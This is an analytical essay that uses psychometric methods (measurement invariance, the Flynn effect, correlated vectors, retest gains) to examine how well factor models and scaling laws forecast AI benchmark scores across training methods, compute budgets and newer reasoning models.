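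The data don't show which subtest still measures ability as before. If the first does, ability rose by 2 / 0.8 = 2.5 points, and the second subtest became 8 points easier for people of equal ability. If the second does, ability rose by 12.5 points, and the first became 8 points harder. To tell which is right, researchers need an anchor, a subtest they have outside reasons to trust. AI forecasters have the same problem when they suspect that developers have trained for some benchmarks but don't know which.

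Checking only the loadings would miss all this, because both stayed at 0.8. *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis* (Wicherts and Dolan, 2010) reports a real case from a Dutch intelligence test for children. When ethnic groups were compared, the test's bias against minorities seemed small if the analysis ignored intercepts and severe if it included them.

New editions of a test also complicate comparisons, because publishers rewrite questions and change the scoring. Beaujean (2014) found that few measures on the Wechsler scales were invariant across editions, so a difference between raw averages gives only preliminary evidence about the size of the Flynn effect. But invariance between cohorts did hold in the German-speaking samples tested on Raven's matrices, which makes a real improvement in solving matrices more likely. Those samples took only one kind of test, though,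 so we can't tell from them whether other abilities improved too.

### The method of correlated vectors

The method of correlated vectors is another way to check whether gains follow the general factor. It needs only each subtest's loading on that factor and its gain, which the researcher correlates across subtests. Arthur Jensen devised the method to study differences between population groups, and others have applied it to gains over time. The following numbers are invented.

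| Subtest | Loading on the general factor | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 4 |
| Arithmetic | 0.7 | 2 |
| Similarities | 0.6 | 9 |
| Mazes | 0.5 | 7 |
| Coding | 0.4 | 8 |

The average loading is 0.6 and the average gain is 6. For vocabulary, the loading is 0.2 above average and the gain is 2 below, so their product is −0.4. The five products add up to −1.3. The squared deviations add up to 0.10 for the loadings and 34 for the gains, so the correlation is −1.3 / √(0.10 × 34) = −0.71. The subtests that depend most on the general factor gained least. If only general ability had risen, each gain would have been proportional to its loading, and the correlation would have been 1.

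*Is the Flynn effect on g?* (te Nijenhuis and van der Flier, 2013) pooled 11 results from 16,663 people, using only studies with at least seven subtests. It estimated a correlation of −0.38 between subtests' g loadings and their Flynn-effect gains. Individual studies disagree, and Pietschnig and Voracek mention one that found a positive relationship.

Retesting also raises scores. *Retesting in selection*, a 2007 meta-analysis by Hausknecht and colleagues, combined 107 samples totaling 134,436 people and found an average gain of 0.26 standard deviations, or about 4 IQ points. The gain was larger when people received coaching or took the same form of the test twice.

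te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier (2007) combined 64 test-retest studies, with about 27,000 people, and reported a correlation of −1.00 between loadings and gains after correcting for statistical artefacts. These were studies of practice alone, without coaching. Earlier results that they review vary widely. In one experiment, the correlation was −0.08 for practice and −0.87 in both coaching conditions, while another study of practice found values from −0.11 to −0.86.

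They also analysed South African data in which people took Raven's matrices before and after training. The training raised scores but made them less closely related to the general factor. They think this is why such gains did not carry over to other cognitive tests or to outcomes outside testing that depend on general ability. Coaching an AI model on a benchmark could likewise raise its score without a matching gain in general capability, which would mislead a forecaster.

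### Objections to correlated vectors

The correlation between gains and loadings depends on how gains differ between subtests, not on their average size. If general ability rises by 10 points, the loadings in the table imply gains of 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 points on the five subtests. If practice with particular kinds of question adds another 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 points, the total gains are 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. Their correlation with the loadings is exactly −1, although 60% of the total gain comes from general ability. Even the −1.00 for retesting is therefore compatible with a rise in the general factor. Coaching gains do not carry over to other tests, which is stronger evidence that the factor did not rise.

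A high positive correlation between gains and loadings can also mislead. If the gains were 18, 17, 16, 15 and 14, the correlation would be 1. But a rise in general ability alone would add twice as much to vocabulary (loading 0.8) as to coding (loading 0.4). Vocabulary gains 18 and coding 14, so some intercepts must have changed. In a similar case with real data, Jensen's method seemed to confirm that group differences in a Dutch and a South African data set reflected the general factor. Multigroup factor analysis of the same data rejected invariance, so it is unclear whether the tests measured the same abilities in each group.

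Most test batteries also have few subtests. With five subtests, the 95% interval around the correlation of −0.71 runs from about −0.98 to 0.47. Pooling studies reduces the uncertainty, but the Flynn-effect estimate is still based on only five papers. The method would work even less well on AI benchmarks with uniformly high loadings, because small errors could change the order of the loadings.

In their meta-analysis, Pietschnig and Voracek conclude that gains were larger on tests less related to the general factor, but they didn't estimate the tests' loadings on that factor from their samples. They assumed, following earlier research, that crystallized tests depend most on the general factor and fluid tests least. Their conclusion therefore largely restates the finding that fluid scores rose fastest. If fluid tests have higher loadings than crystallized ones, the same gains would support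 the opposite conclusion.

### Proposed causes

Schooling can explain some of the rise in crystallized scores, which measure knowledge. Pietschnig and Voracek found that these scores rose more where economic output per person grew faster, which may reflect spending on education. But fluid scores, which measure abstract reasoning, rose about twice as fast, even though schools teach abstract puzzles less directly than knowledge. Gains also appear in children too young for school, and they remain substantial after researchers control for education.

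Flynn thought that modern life had changed people's habits of thought. Asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common, someone in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. A person today is more likely to say that both are mammals, which earns full marks on the Similarities subtest. The earlier answer reflects more interest in what animals are for than in how to classify them, not an inability to reason.

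Mark Fox and Ainsley Mitchum used a similar idea to make a prediction about matrix problems, in which the solver completes a grid of patterns. Some problems only require matching shapes that look alike. Others require matching things that look different but play the same role, for example when circles grow larger along one row and dots become more numerous along the next. Fox and Mitchum argue that later generations find this more abstract matching easier than earlier generations did. If so, when two people from different generations have the same total score, the one born later should do relatively better on the abstract problems and worse on the others.

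They later tested the idea on series of letters and words, using two cohorts tested at the same age, 20 years apart. The predicted difference appeared, and ageing can't explain it because the cohorts were the same age. People with equal total scores had therefore solved the problems in different ways. Two language models with equal benchmark scores could differ in the same way if one recalls answers and the other works them out.

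Armstrong and Woodley (2014) propose that the Flynn effect and retest gains both arise because people learn rules that solve particular kinds of problem. This would explain why both kinds of gain tend to be unrelated or negatively related to g loadings, but the evidence for that pattern comes from the method of correlated vectors and is subject to its weaknesses.

More guessing also contributed to the gains, according to two studies that Pietschnig and Voracek cite. People who guess when unsure score higher on multiple-choice tests than people who leave blanks. Large gains remained after the researchers adjusted for guessing, and scores had begun to rise before tests that invite it, such as Raven's matrices (1938), came into wide use.

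Better health could have raised ability itself. Average gains fell from 7.2 points a decade between the world wars to 2.1 around the Second World War, which might reflect poor nutrition and stress, although Pietschnig and Voracek did not test this directly. Countries with more infectious disease have lower average scores, but they also differ in many other ways. Falling lead exposure coincided with rising scores in the United States, but it can't explain the large gains of the 1920s, and the worldwide rise slowed in the mid-1970s, around the time countries began to phase out leaded petrol.

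Pietschnig and Voracek doubt that any single cause fully explains the Flynn effect. They favour an account that combines safer and healthier conditions, which changed how people develop, with social multipliers, in which more able people create more demanding surroundings that raise everyone's ability further. They report no direct evidence for the multipliers.

### What carries over to AI models

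In human test scores, correlations within a generation are a poor guide to gains between generations. Children who do well on the Similarities subtest usually do well on Arithmetic. Yet American children gained 24 points on Similarities between generations and only about 2 on Arithmetic. If the two subtests correlate at 0.6, the predicted gain on Arithmetic would be about 14 points. The correlations can still be useful for comparing children within either generation. Likewise, a forecaster could predict differences among today's models well and still misjudge the effects of the next training method.

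The intercept shifts also closely resemble the lead of newer models on MMLU at equal compute, which disappeared after equal practice. AI researchers have an advantage here because they can give two models the same training and test them again, whereas researchers can't change the education of the Dutch adults of 1967 to match that of the 1990s.

The Flynn effect was unplanned, and most people never saw the test questions in advance, whereas AI developers choose what their models will be good at and can see many of the tests while training them. Coaching studies are therefore a closer precedent for benchmark-targeted training, although a few hours of coaching change a person far less than further training can change a network. Developers also alter the network itself between generations, whereas human biology changed little between 1967 and 1999. Because of these differences, stable factor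 loadings in people would be weak evidence that loadings will stay stable in models.

Sampling also differs between human and AI test data. Draft boards test large numbers of mostly unrelated young men every year, so even small intercept differences are detectable. A typical score matrix has far fewer models, many of them fine-tuned from the same base, and which models are included depends on what developers release. Who takes the test affects human averages too. Scores on the Scholastic Aptitude Test, an American college entrance exam, fell while IQ scores rose, probably because students from a wider range of backgrounds began to take it. Similarly, adding many small distilled models could lower a leaderboard's average without any model getting worse.

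### Latent structure in people and language models

These comparisons would be more informative if tests measured the same abilities in people and in models. Both groups show a positive manifold, and the general factor that Ilić and Gignac found in language models was stronger than the human one. But a positive manifold has several possible causes, so finding one in both groups doesn't show that the factors are equivalent.

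Matrix puzzles give some reason for doubt. In people, they are among the best single indicators of the general factor. But in the small sample of models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, scores on a picture version barely correlated with results on standard benchmarks, though poor image interpretation could have hidden good reasoning. Sühr and colleagues found a clearer mismatch between the factor loadings of people and GPT-4, but they used a personality questionnaire, which has no correct answers.

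A direct test would give people and many separately trained models the same cognitive tests, with questions written after the models' training ended. Researchers would first check whether the same subtests group together in both samples, then compare loadings and intercepts. The tests would have to be hard enough to separate the models and easy enough to separate the people. Presenting each puzzle in both text and picture versions would help distinguish weak reasoning from weak vision. Researchers could easily recruit a thousand people, but they would have difficulty finding even a hundred leading models with independent origins.

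## Which capabilities follow pretraining compute and which follow later training

Researchers can estimate how much computation went into training many AI models, a quantity with no close counterpart in people. One hypothesis is that breadth of knowledge follows pretraining compute, because a model learns most of its facts during that stage, while mathematics, coding and instruction following also depend on post-training compute. Hardy and colleagues found that larger models have an extra advantage on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, which fits this hypothesis. The weak transfer from mathematics training to tests of knowledge also fits it.

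If the hypothesis is right, the correlation between knowledge and mathematics depends partly on how developers divide their computing budgets. Suppose pretraining adds an amount p to both skills, and post-training adds an amount q to mathematics only:

**knowledge = p**

**mathematics = p + q**

If p and q vary equally across models and correlate at r, the two skills correlate at √((1 + r) / 2).

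| How developers set the two budgets | r | Correlation between the skills |
|---|---|---|
| They always raise both together | 1 | 1.00 |
| The budgets are unrelated | 0 | 0.71 |
| More post-training tends to go with less pretraining | −0.5 | 0.50 |

Training has the same effects in every row; only the budgets differ. If developers add only post-training, a regression fitted to any of these populations wrongly predicts a rise in knowledge, much as in the earlier example of reasoning and knowledge.

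### A boundary for each level of pretraining compute

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked what score a developer can expect after post-training, given the base model's pretraining compute. They used about 5,000 existing results, mostly from Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models, and tested another 2,400 models.

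For each benchmark, they estimated the score that 98% of models at a given level of compute do not exceed. They described this boundary with an S-shaped curve:

**98th-percentile score = floor + range / (1 + e^(−(a + b × log compute)))**

Because b cannot be negative, the boundary never falls as compute rises. To place the boundary near the top of the scores, the fitting procedure weights each point of error about 49 times as heavily for models above it as for models below it.

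Zhang and colleagues avoided the highest score because it tends to rise with the number of models tested, even if training has not improved. A single unusual model could also determine the highest score. One version of Llama-3.2-1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning tasks, and 48% on the hardest problems in MATH. The next-best models built on the same base scored 36% and 8%.

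To test whether the boundary lasts, the researchers split the leaderboard models into four periods: up to June 2024, then each quarter until March 2025. They fitted the curve to one period and checked it on the next, within the range of compute that both periods covered. The coverage error is the share of later models at or below the old curve, minus 98%. If that share is only 95%, the error is −3 percentage points, and the boundary has moved up.

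| Benchmark | Boundary at 10²⁴ operations | Check on the next period | Typical gain from post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 56.3% | Within 2 points | Small |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | Within 2 points | Small |
| BBH | 70.0% | Within 2 points | Small |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 53.5% | Within 2 points | Small |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.8% | Too low in the earliest test | Large |
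| MATH, hardest problems | 53.9% | Too low, most clearly in the earliest test | Large |

The last column comes from comparing base models with post-trained ones. Base models are already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but well below it on MATH and IFEval, as the hypothesis predicts. Mathematics is also where the boundary kept rising.

A coverage error within 2 points is a loose standard, because the curve is meant to leave 2% of models above it and an error of −2 means that 4% exceed it. On later models, the S-shaped curve had an average error of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignores compute. Accounting for compute therefore reduces the error, but not by much on this measure.

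The grading method may also have kept some boundaries from moving, because models can't reason in writing on the leaderboard's GPQA and MuSR tests. Post-training can matter more under other test conditions. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised a model's score on GPQA Diamond, GPQA's hardest subset, by 15 points.

### Small models

Zhang and colleagues also fitted the boundary as a function of model size and release date, using data that included the newer models they had tested. Over the period covered by the data, the attainable score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. They conclude that scale still limits knowledge, while small models can approach the top score in mathematics.

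Their equation gives size a larger effect on mathematics than this conclusion might suggest. On the log-odds scale, where the S-shaped curve becomes a straight line, the late-period effect of size is 0.76 for MATH and 0.47 for MMLU-Pro. If the equation uses natural logarithms, it implies the following attainable scores.

| Parameters | MATH, hardest problems | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 69% | 24% |
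| 13 billion | 94% | 52% |
| 70 billion | 98% | 71% |

Shrinking a model from 13 billion parameters to 1 billion lowers its score by about 25 points in mathematics and 28 in knowledge. Above 13 billion, size seems to matter less for mathematics mainly because scores are already near the maximum. Larger models might still do better on a harder mathematics test.

### Models released after March 2025

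Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in March 2025, before many developers of open models had adopted reasoning training. Zhang and colleagues used the leaderboard's procedure to test the 2,400 additional models, which date from April 2024 to March 2026 and include versions of newer base models such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The old boundaries still lay above nearly all the best new scores, except in mathematics, where the boundary rose mainly at high compute.

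This check can show that a boundary is too low but not that it is too high, because the new models would still have been below the old curve if they had all done worse than expected. The check also used the same grading procedure, so the GPQA and MuSR scores would again leave out any gains that depend on written reasoning.

Leaked questions could explain some of the rise in mathematics. To look for leaks, Zhang and colleagues predicted models' scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from their scores on MATH-500, an older set of problems. They then checked whether models released after the competition on 6 February 2025 did better than predicted. Across 90 models, the difference was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15), and the researchers do not rule out a modest effect.

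Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret. Later models had more reasoning training, which may help more on AIME than on the easier MATH-500. And if later models had seen more of the MATH-500 questions, their predicted AIME scores would be too high, which could hide a leak of AIME questions.

Observational data also cannot show that post-training raised the boundary in mathematics, because the mix of base models changed at the same time. Among bases with at least ten versions in a period, the leaderboard data include 14 versions of Qwen2.5 models from the third quarter of 2024 and 455 from the first quarter of 2025. If developers pretrained newer bases on more mathematics, the boundary would rise at the same compute without any change in post-training. Distillation is another problem, because the compute figure for a small student model leaves out the compute used to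 train its teacher.

Results from a smaller sample of leading models, many of them closed, give the hypothesis some further support. Scores on GPQA Diamond rose with pretraining compute, but scores on MATH and a mock version of AIME did not.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the six benchmarks with principal components. The first three captured about 95% of the variance, and only the first rose clearly with pretraining compute. The method partly guarantees this result, which they found surprising. Principal components are uncorrelated with one another across models, so if the first has a correlation of 0.8 with log compute, no other component can have a correlation with log compute above 0.6. The result is still useful to forecasters because it suggests that more pretraining mostly moves models along the general factor, and that differences in their skill profiles have other causes.

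### Statistical models that combine compute and skills

The boundary method treats each benchmark separately. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, instead estimate several skills at once and relate each to the size of the model and the amount of text it read. They group models into families that share a design and training data. In simplified form, their equations are:

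**skill = family effect + effect of size and training text**

**expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(sum of loadings × skills + offset)))**

Here g is the score from guessing, such as 0.25 on a test with four options. The effect of model size and the amount of training text depends on the logarithm of each and the product of the two logarithms. This effect has the same form in every model family, while the family effect represents how efficiently a family turns size and text into skill.

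Cai and colleagues fitted this to 285 models from 170 families on 12 benchmarks. Four skills did best on a criterion that rewards close fit but penalises complexity. To make the skills interpretable, the researchers chose four benchmarks and required each to depend on only one skill: MATH on mathematics, IFEval on instruction following, HellaSwag on common sense, and BBH on logical and linguistic reasoning. The other benchmarks could depend on any of the four. MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, depended strongly on the mathematics skill, and TruthfulQA depended strongly on instruction following.

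In this framework, two skills can correlate because size and training text improve both, or because families that are unusually good at one are also good at the other. Suppose scale adds 1 to the variance of each skill and 1 to their covariance, while family effects have a variance of 1 for each skill and correlate at 0.5. The skills then correlate at (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. If a new training method makes the family effects unrelated, the correlation falls to 0.5, even though the benefits of scale have not changed. In the real data, the family effects for BBH correlated at more than 0.5 with those for both MATH and HellaSwag.

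Cai and colleagues treat a base model and its instruction-tuned version as separate families because the effect of tuning is hard to predict. Llama 3 and Llama 3 Instruct have the same size and pretraining text, so any difference between them is counted as a family effect in the equation. This assumes that tuning adds the same amount to a skill in a small model as in a large one.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* introduces the structured capabilities model, in which model size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence scores with some error. Ordinary factor analysis, by contrast, has no term for model size, so the largest factor often becomes a proxy for the number of parameters. Scaling models include size, but they ignore measurement error and can represent quirks of particular benchmarks as capabilities.

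The model was fitted to leaderboard results, including separate scores for the tasks in BBH. It fitted better than ordinary factor analysis on measures that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fit more accurately than an approach based on observational scaling laws, which use principal components. Removing the effect of size, like adjusting for release date, can also remove real differences in ability, so the factor's disappearance doesn't show that general ability is an illusion.

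Neither framework includes post-training compute. Suppose two models have the same size and were pretrained on the same amount of text, but one developer used a hundred times as much compute for reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues' equation can account for the difference only as a family effect, which a forecaster cannot know until someone has tested a model from that family.

### Post-training gains depend on pretraining

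An experiment in *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo et al., 2026) suggests that pretraining and post-training do not make separate contributions that a forecaster could add up, which would make the hypothesis harder to use. The researchers asked models for step-by-step instructions, for example on selling a share in a flat. A judge model then checked whether each answer contained an error serious enough to prevent success, such as leaving out a legally required waiting period. The score is the percentage of answers with no such error.

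Checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, all received the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

| Stage of post-training | Gain at 10% of pretraining | Gain at 100% of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Between 3.4 and 5.4 points | Between 3.4 and 5.4 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.6 points | 20.3 points |

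The same reinforcement learning recipe produced a gain almost six times as large after full pretraining. Chang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mainly shapes surface behaviour, while reinforcement learning amplifies abilities already acquired in pretraining.

An S-shaped curve could account for only part of this growth, by making the same improvement in skill add fewer points to a score near zero than to one near 50%. Fine-tuning added at least 3.39 points, so the earliest checkpoint must have scored at least that much before reinforcement learning. From there, a gain of 3.56 points corresponds to a rise in skill of at most 0.76 on the log-odds scale. That rise would add no more than about 19 points anywhere on the curve, less than the 20.3 points the fully pretrained model gained.

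If the scores follow such a curve, reinforcement learning must have added more skill to the later checkpoint, and Cai and colleagues' assumption of a constant effect would be wrong for this task. However, the experiment covers only one model and one kind of task, and the same judge model supplied both the rewards and the scores. In a related experiment with finished models, other judges confirmed that reinforcement learning had improved the answers.

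The benefit of further pretraining does not seem to come mainly from memorising the web pages behind the test questions. Showing the 7-billion-parameter model those pages up to ten times raised its score by at most 3.3 points. Post-training can also raise scores on knowledge tests. Reinforcement learning on how-to instructions raised the MMLU-Pro score of Olmo-3-7B-Think, the reasoning version of the model, from 44.5% to 49.6%. Two Qwen models gained 1.5 points and 1 point. The rewards contained few new facts, so the training probably helped the models use knowledge they already had.

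### Uneven returns within pretraining

Pretraining compute doesn't have a uniform effect either. *ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026) reports benchmark scores for base checkpoints of an open 7-billion-parameter model throughout pretraining, with no fine-tuning before each test. Scores on knowledge and question-answering benchmarks generally improved, but at different rates and times. Mathematics and coding scores improved in different intervals and fluctuated more. The team treats these curves as descriptive. The mix of text changed during training, with more code and mathematics in the second stage, so the curves can't separate the effect of more compute from that of different data.

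Two models with equal pretraining compute can have different skill profiles before any post-training, because the order of the training text can matter. The ZGCM Team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on general text ordered from simple to complex vocabulary, with code and mathematics mixed in separately. The model became better at predicting code and slightly better at predicting mathematics, but slightly worse at predicting general text. The team warns that its code comparison shows only the direction of the effect.

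More post-training doesn't improve every skill it is meant to. The ZGCM Team found that too many examples of long reasoning made the model worse at following instructions, and adjusted the training mixture to reduce this effect. A single figure for post-training compute would hide this trade-off between reasoning and instruction following, which both depend on later training.

### Estimating post-training compute

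Testing the hypothesis properly would require figures for both pretraining compute and later training compute, but developers rarely publish figures for later training. Zhang and colleagues use pretraining compute partly because developers report it more consistently than any other resource. Outsiders can roughly estimate later training compute when a developer describes its training in detail.

ZGCM-1 was trained on about 4.8 trillion tokens before post-training. Its supervised fine-tuning made ten passes over 19.5 billion tokens, or about 195 billion in total. For a model of fixed size, compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so fine-tuning used about 4% as much compute as the earlier stages. (If 19.5 billion is the total for all ten passes, the figure is 0.4%.) These estimates leave out the extra compute needed to process long documents and the compute spent generating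 some of the examples with other models.

The estimate also depends on where pretraining ends. The 4.8 trillion tokens include 0.6 trillion from "mid-training", a stage that still uses next-token prediction but adds instructions, worked reasoning and records of tool use. If mid-training counts as later training, the later stages used about 19% as much compute as general pretraining, rather than 4%. Two developers with identical training could therefore report very different ratios.

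Reinforcement learning is harder to estimate because the model generates much of its own training text. In one configuration that the ZGCM Team explored, each step could produce 3,072 responses of up to 65,536 tokens each, or about 200 million tokens in total. A thousand such steps could generate as many tokens as all the fine-tuning used. A reliable estimate would require the number of steps and the typical response length.

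### Compute at answer time

Benchmark scores depend on the compute used at answer time as well as on the two kinds of training compute. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of answer-time compute at the UK AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks. The models could use 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, summarise earlier work when it became too long, and submit up to 999 answers.

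The table compares the largest budget in common use with the one in the study. The last column shows each gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget, because the increases differ greatly in size.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Average gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
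| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues say both software benchmarks leave little room for improvement beyond the usual budgets. But the small gain on TerminalBench mostly reflects a small increase in budget, since all six models were still improving when they reached the limit.

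Humanity's Last Exam is a partial exception to the idea that knowledge follows pretraining, since a larger answer-time budget raised its scores. Some of this gain probably comes from repeated guessing, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was right. The gain was 15.5 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 8.3 when it was not. The FrontierMath result is imprecise because the study used only 12 problems and gains varied widely between models.

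Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. They solved more tasks, including harder ones, and on most benchmarks they solved them more reliably. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of the later ones.

The budget can therefore change a benchmark's loading as well as its intercept. Suppose an older model scores 20% with a small budget and 22% with a large one, while a newer model scores 30% and 45%. The larger budget widens the gap between them from 10 points to 23. If the models differ by one unit of general ability, the benchmark's loading has more than doubled, although neither model was trained further. A forecaster who combines old scores from small budgets with new scores from large ones could mistake this increase for an effect of the new training method.

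## How factor-based forecasts did on later models

In an out-of-time test, a researcher fits a statistical model to the scores of earlier AI models, predicts the scores of later ones and compares the predictions with the actual scores. Few published tests of factor models are of this kind. Most accuracy figures come from an easier test, in which the AI models used for fitting are as recent as those used for testing.

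### Observational scaling laws

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto set out to predict performance on difficult tasks from ordinary benchmarks. Ordinary scaling laws relate performance directly to training compute. They work best within a family such as Llama 2, whose models share a training recipe, because families differ greatly in how much they gain from the same compute. Ruan and colleagues instead put a few capabilities between compute and the target task. Their method has four steps:

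1. Collect many models' scores on standard benchmarks. They used 77 base models from 21 families, with benchmarks such as MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval.
2. Calculate the first three principal components and treat them as capabilities. These captured about 97% of the variance, and the first alone captured nearly 80%.
3. Within each family, fit a straight line that relates each capability to the logarithm of training compute.
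4. Across all families, fit one S-shaped curve that relates the capabilities to the target task.

In simplified form, the equations for the last two steps are:

**capability = family constant + family efficiency × log(compute)**

**target score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(constant + weighted sum of capabilities)))**

Suppose a target task depends on a single capability, with a weight of 2 and a constant of −3. Two models from different families use the same compute, but one reaches a capability of 1.5 and the other reaches 0.8, so their expected scores are 50% and 20%. If the less efficient family's next model uses more compute and also reaches 1.5, its expected score is also 50%.

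If a new training method only makes a model family more efficient, such a forecast doesn't become less accurate, because the new model's own benchmark scores reflect its higher capability. The forecast fails if the method changes how the target depends on the capabilities, because the curve in step 4 comes from older models.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 don't require compute figures, so they also work for models such as GPT-4, whose developers don't disclose those figures. But they do require the new model's benchmark scores, so on their own they can only predict how an existing model will do on another task. Forecasting the performance of a model that nobody has trained yet also requires step 3.

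### Forecasts before reasoning models

For most of their tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to 47 models that had used no more compute than Llama-2-7B, then predicted the scores of 30 that had used more. The tasks included some, such as unscrambling words, that earlier researchers had called "emergent" because performance seemed to jump with scale. The capabilities predicted these scores much more accurately than compute did, even when most of the smaller models did poorly on the task.

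Factor-based forecasts were also tested on agent tasks. The top tenth of models were held out on each of two collections of tasks: GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. The curves fitted to weaker models predicted the held-out scores closely, although those scores were more than 10% higher than any in the fitting data. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, had a large weight in both forecasts. The result is encouraging, but three scores from two models are too few to estimate a typical error.

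*PACE* (2026) gives a reason to expect such forecasts to work. Repairing software in SWE-bench takes planning, code generation and verification, and cheaper benchmarks measure all three. The argument depends on those benchmarks covering everything SWE-bench requires, including any ability to keep a long project on course.

Ruan and colleagues also forecast the gains from two prompting methods on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Chain-of-thought prompting shows the model worked examples with written reasoning. Self-consistency samples several chains of reasoning (five in this study) and takes the most common answer. They fitted separate curves to the smaller models' scores with and without each method, and the gap between two curves is the predicted gain. They removed GSM8K from the input benchmarks so the task wouldn't be trivial. The curves predicted the larger models'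 scores well, and the gain from chain-of-thought prompting grew faster with capability than the gain from self-consistency.

The strongest test came from predictions that Ruan and colleagues registered in May 2024. They later checked the predictions on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions still held. But they stopped collecting models on 1 September 2024, eleven days before OpenAI introduced o1, so all of these results predate reasoning models. They also list fine-tuning and heavier computation at answer time among the conditions they had not studied.

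No published study seems to have repeated the forecasts from weaker to stronger models with reasoning models as the targets. The closest thing to a retest is a comparison in a larger project on filling gaps in the score matrix.

### Two factors in 84 models

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Yuchen Zeng and Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft Research collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks as of May 2026. The 2,604 scores fill 23.3% of the model-by-benchmark matrix. Every model has at least 15 scores, and every benchmark has at least eight. They label 51 of the models as reasoning models and 31 as non-reasoning models, and leave two unlabelled.

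To choose the number of factors, the researchers hid some scores and predicted them from the rest. Two factors gave the lowest error. When they held out the newest 17 models as a block, two factors remained best on the log-odds scale, which spreads out scores near 0% and 100%. On the original scale, one, two and three factors did about equally well.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found that two components explained more than 90% of the variance in each of four smaller blocks with no missing scores. This is weaker evidence because some blocks contain few models. The block with 13 benchmarks has only six models, so their scores can vary in at most five independent ways.

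All 133 benchmarks load on the first factor with the same sign and fairly similar strength, so it is close to an overall average. The second factor separates programming and long-document tests from mathematics competitions and tests of online research. It may partly reflect how old the tests are, because the mathematics end includes two competitions from 2026 and the programming end includes older tests such as BigCodeBench.

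Their predictor, BenchPress, converts percentages to log-odds and puts all the benchmarks on a common scale. It then applies the following equation and converts the result back to a percentage.

**prediction = overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + two-factor correction**

The offsets describe how far a model or benchmark is from the overall average. The correction accounts for a model being better at some kinds of task than others. Each model therefore has three fitted numbers, not the two that the paper's summary suggests.

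BenchPress recovered hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 10 or 11 for predicting each benchmark's average. It correctly ordered 92.1% of model pairs whose true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points. On an updated matrix from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, its median error was 4.4 points.

Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because repeated runs of the same test can differ by 1 to 3 points, and different testing software can change a score by more than 5. But the median error doesn't show how large the worst misses are. The intervals that contain the true score 90% of the time are about 27 points wide, so a prediction of 60% would typically come with a range from about 46% to 74%.

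Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried observational scaling laws on the same hidden scores, using the eight benchmarks with the most scores as inputs. The median error was 5.9 points, and it rose to 12.2 when they filled in the whole matrix before calculating the components. The method is therefore still informative for a population made up mostly of reasoning models. However, the comparison doesn't test forecasting across the shift, because reasoning models also supplied much of the data for fitting. It also puts the older method at a disadvantage, since Ruan and colleagues designed it for matrices with less than 5% of scores missing. Zeng and Papailiopoulos accept that the older method is better suited than BenchPress to predicting a stronger model from weaker ones alone.

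### Twenty-seven later models

In their out-of-time test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress on 27 models released between January 2025 (DeepSeek-R1) and November 2025 (GPT-5.1), each with more than 20 known scores. For each model, they fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier, then revealed one, five or ten randomly chosen scores from the new model and predicted the others. The median errors were 9.20, 4.83 and 2.57 points, respectively.

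These figures are somewhat too favourable because the calculation counts every revealed score as a prediction with zero error. Suppose a model has 24 scores, ten of them revealed, and the errors on the 14 hidden ones are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 14 points. The median error on the hidden scores is 7.5 points, but including the ten zeros lowers it to 2.5. The effect is smaller for models with many scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each have at least 65, and their median errors with ten revealed scores were 4.2, 4.2 and 5.7 points. The typical error on hidden scores when ten are revealed is therefore probably well above 2.57 points.

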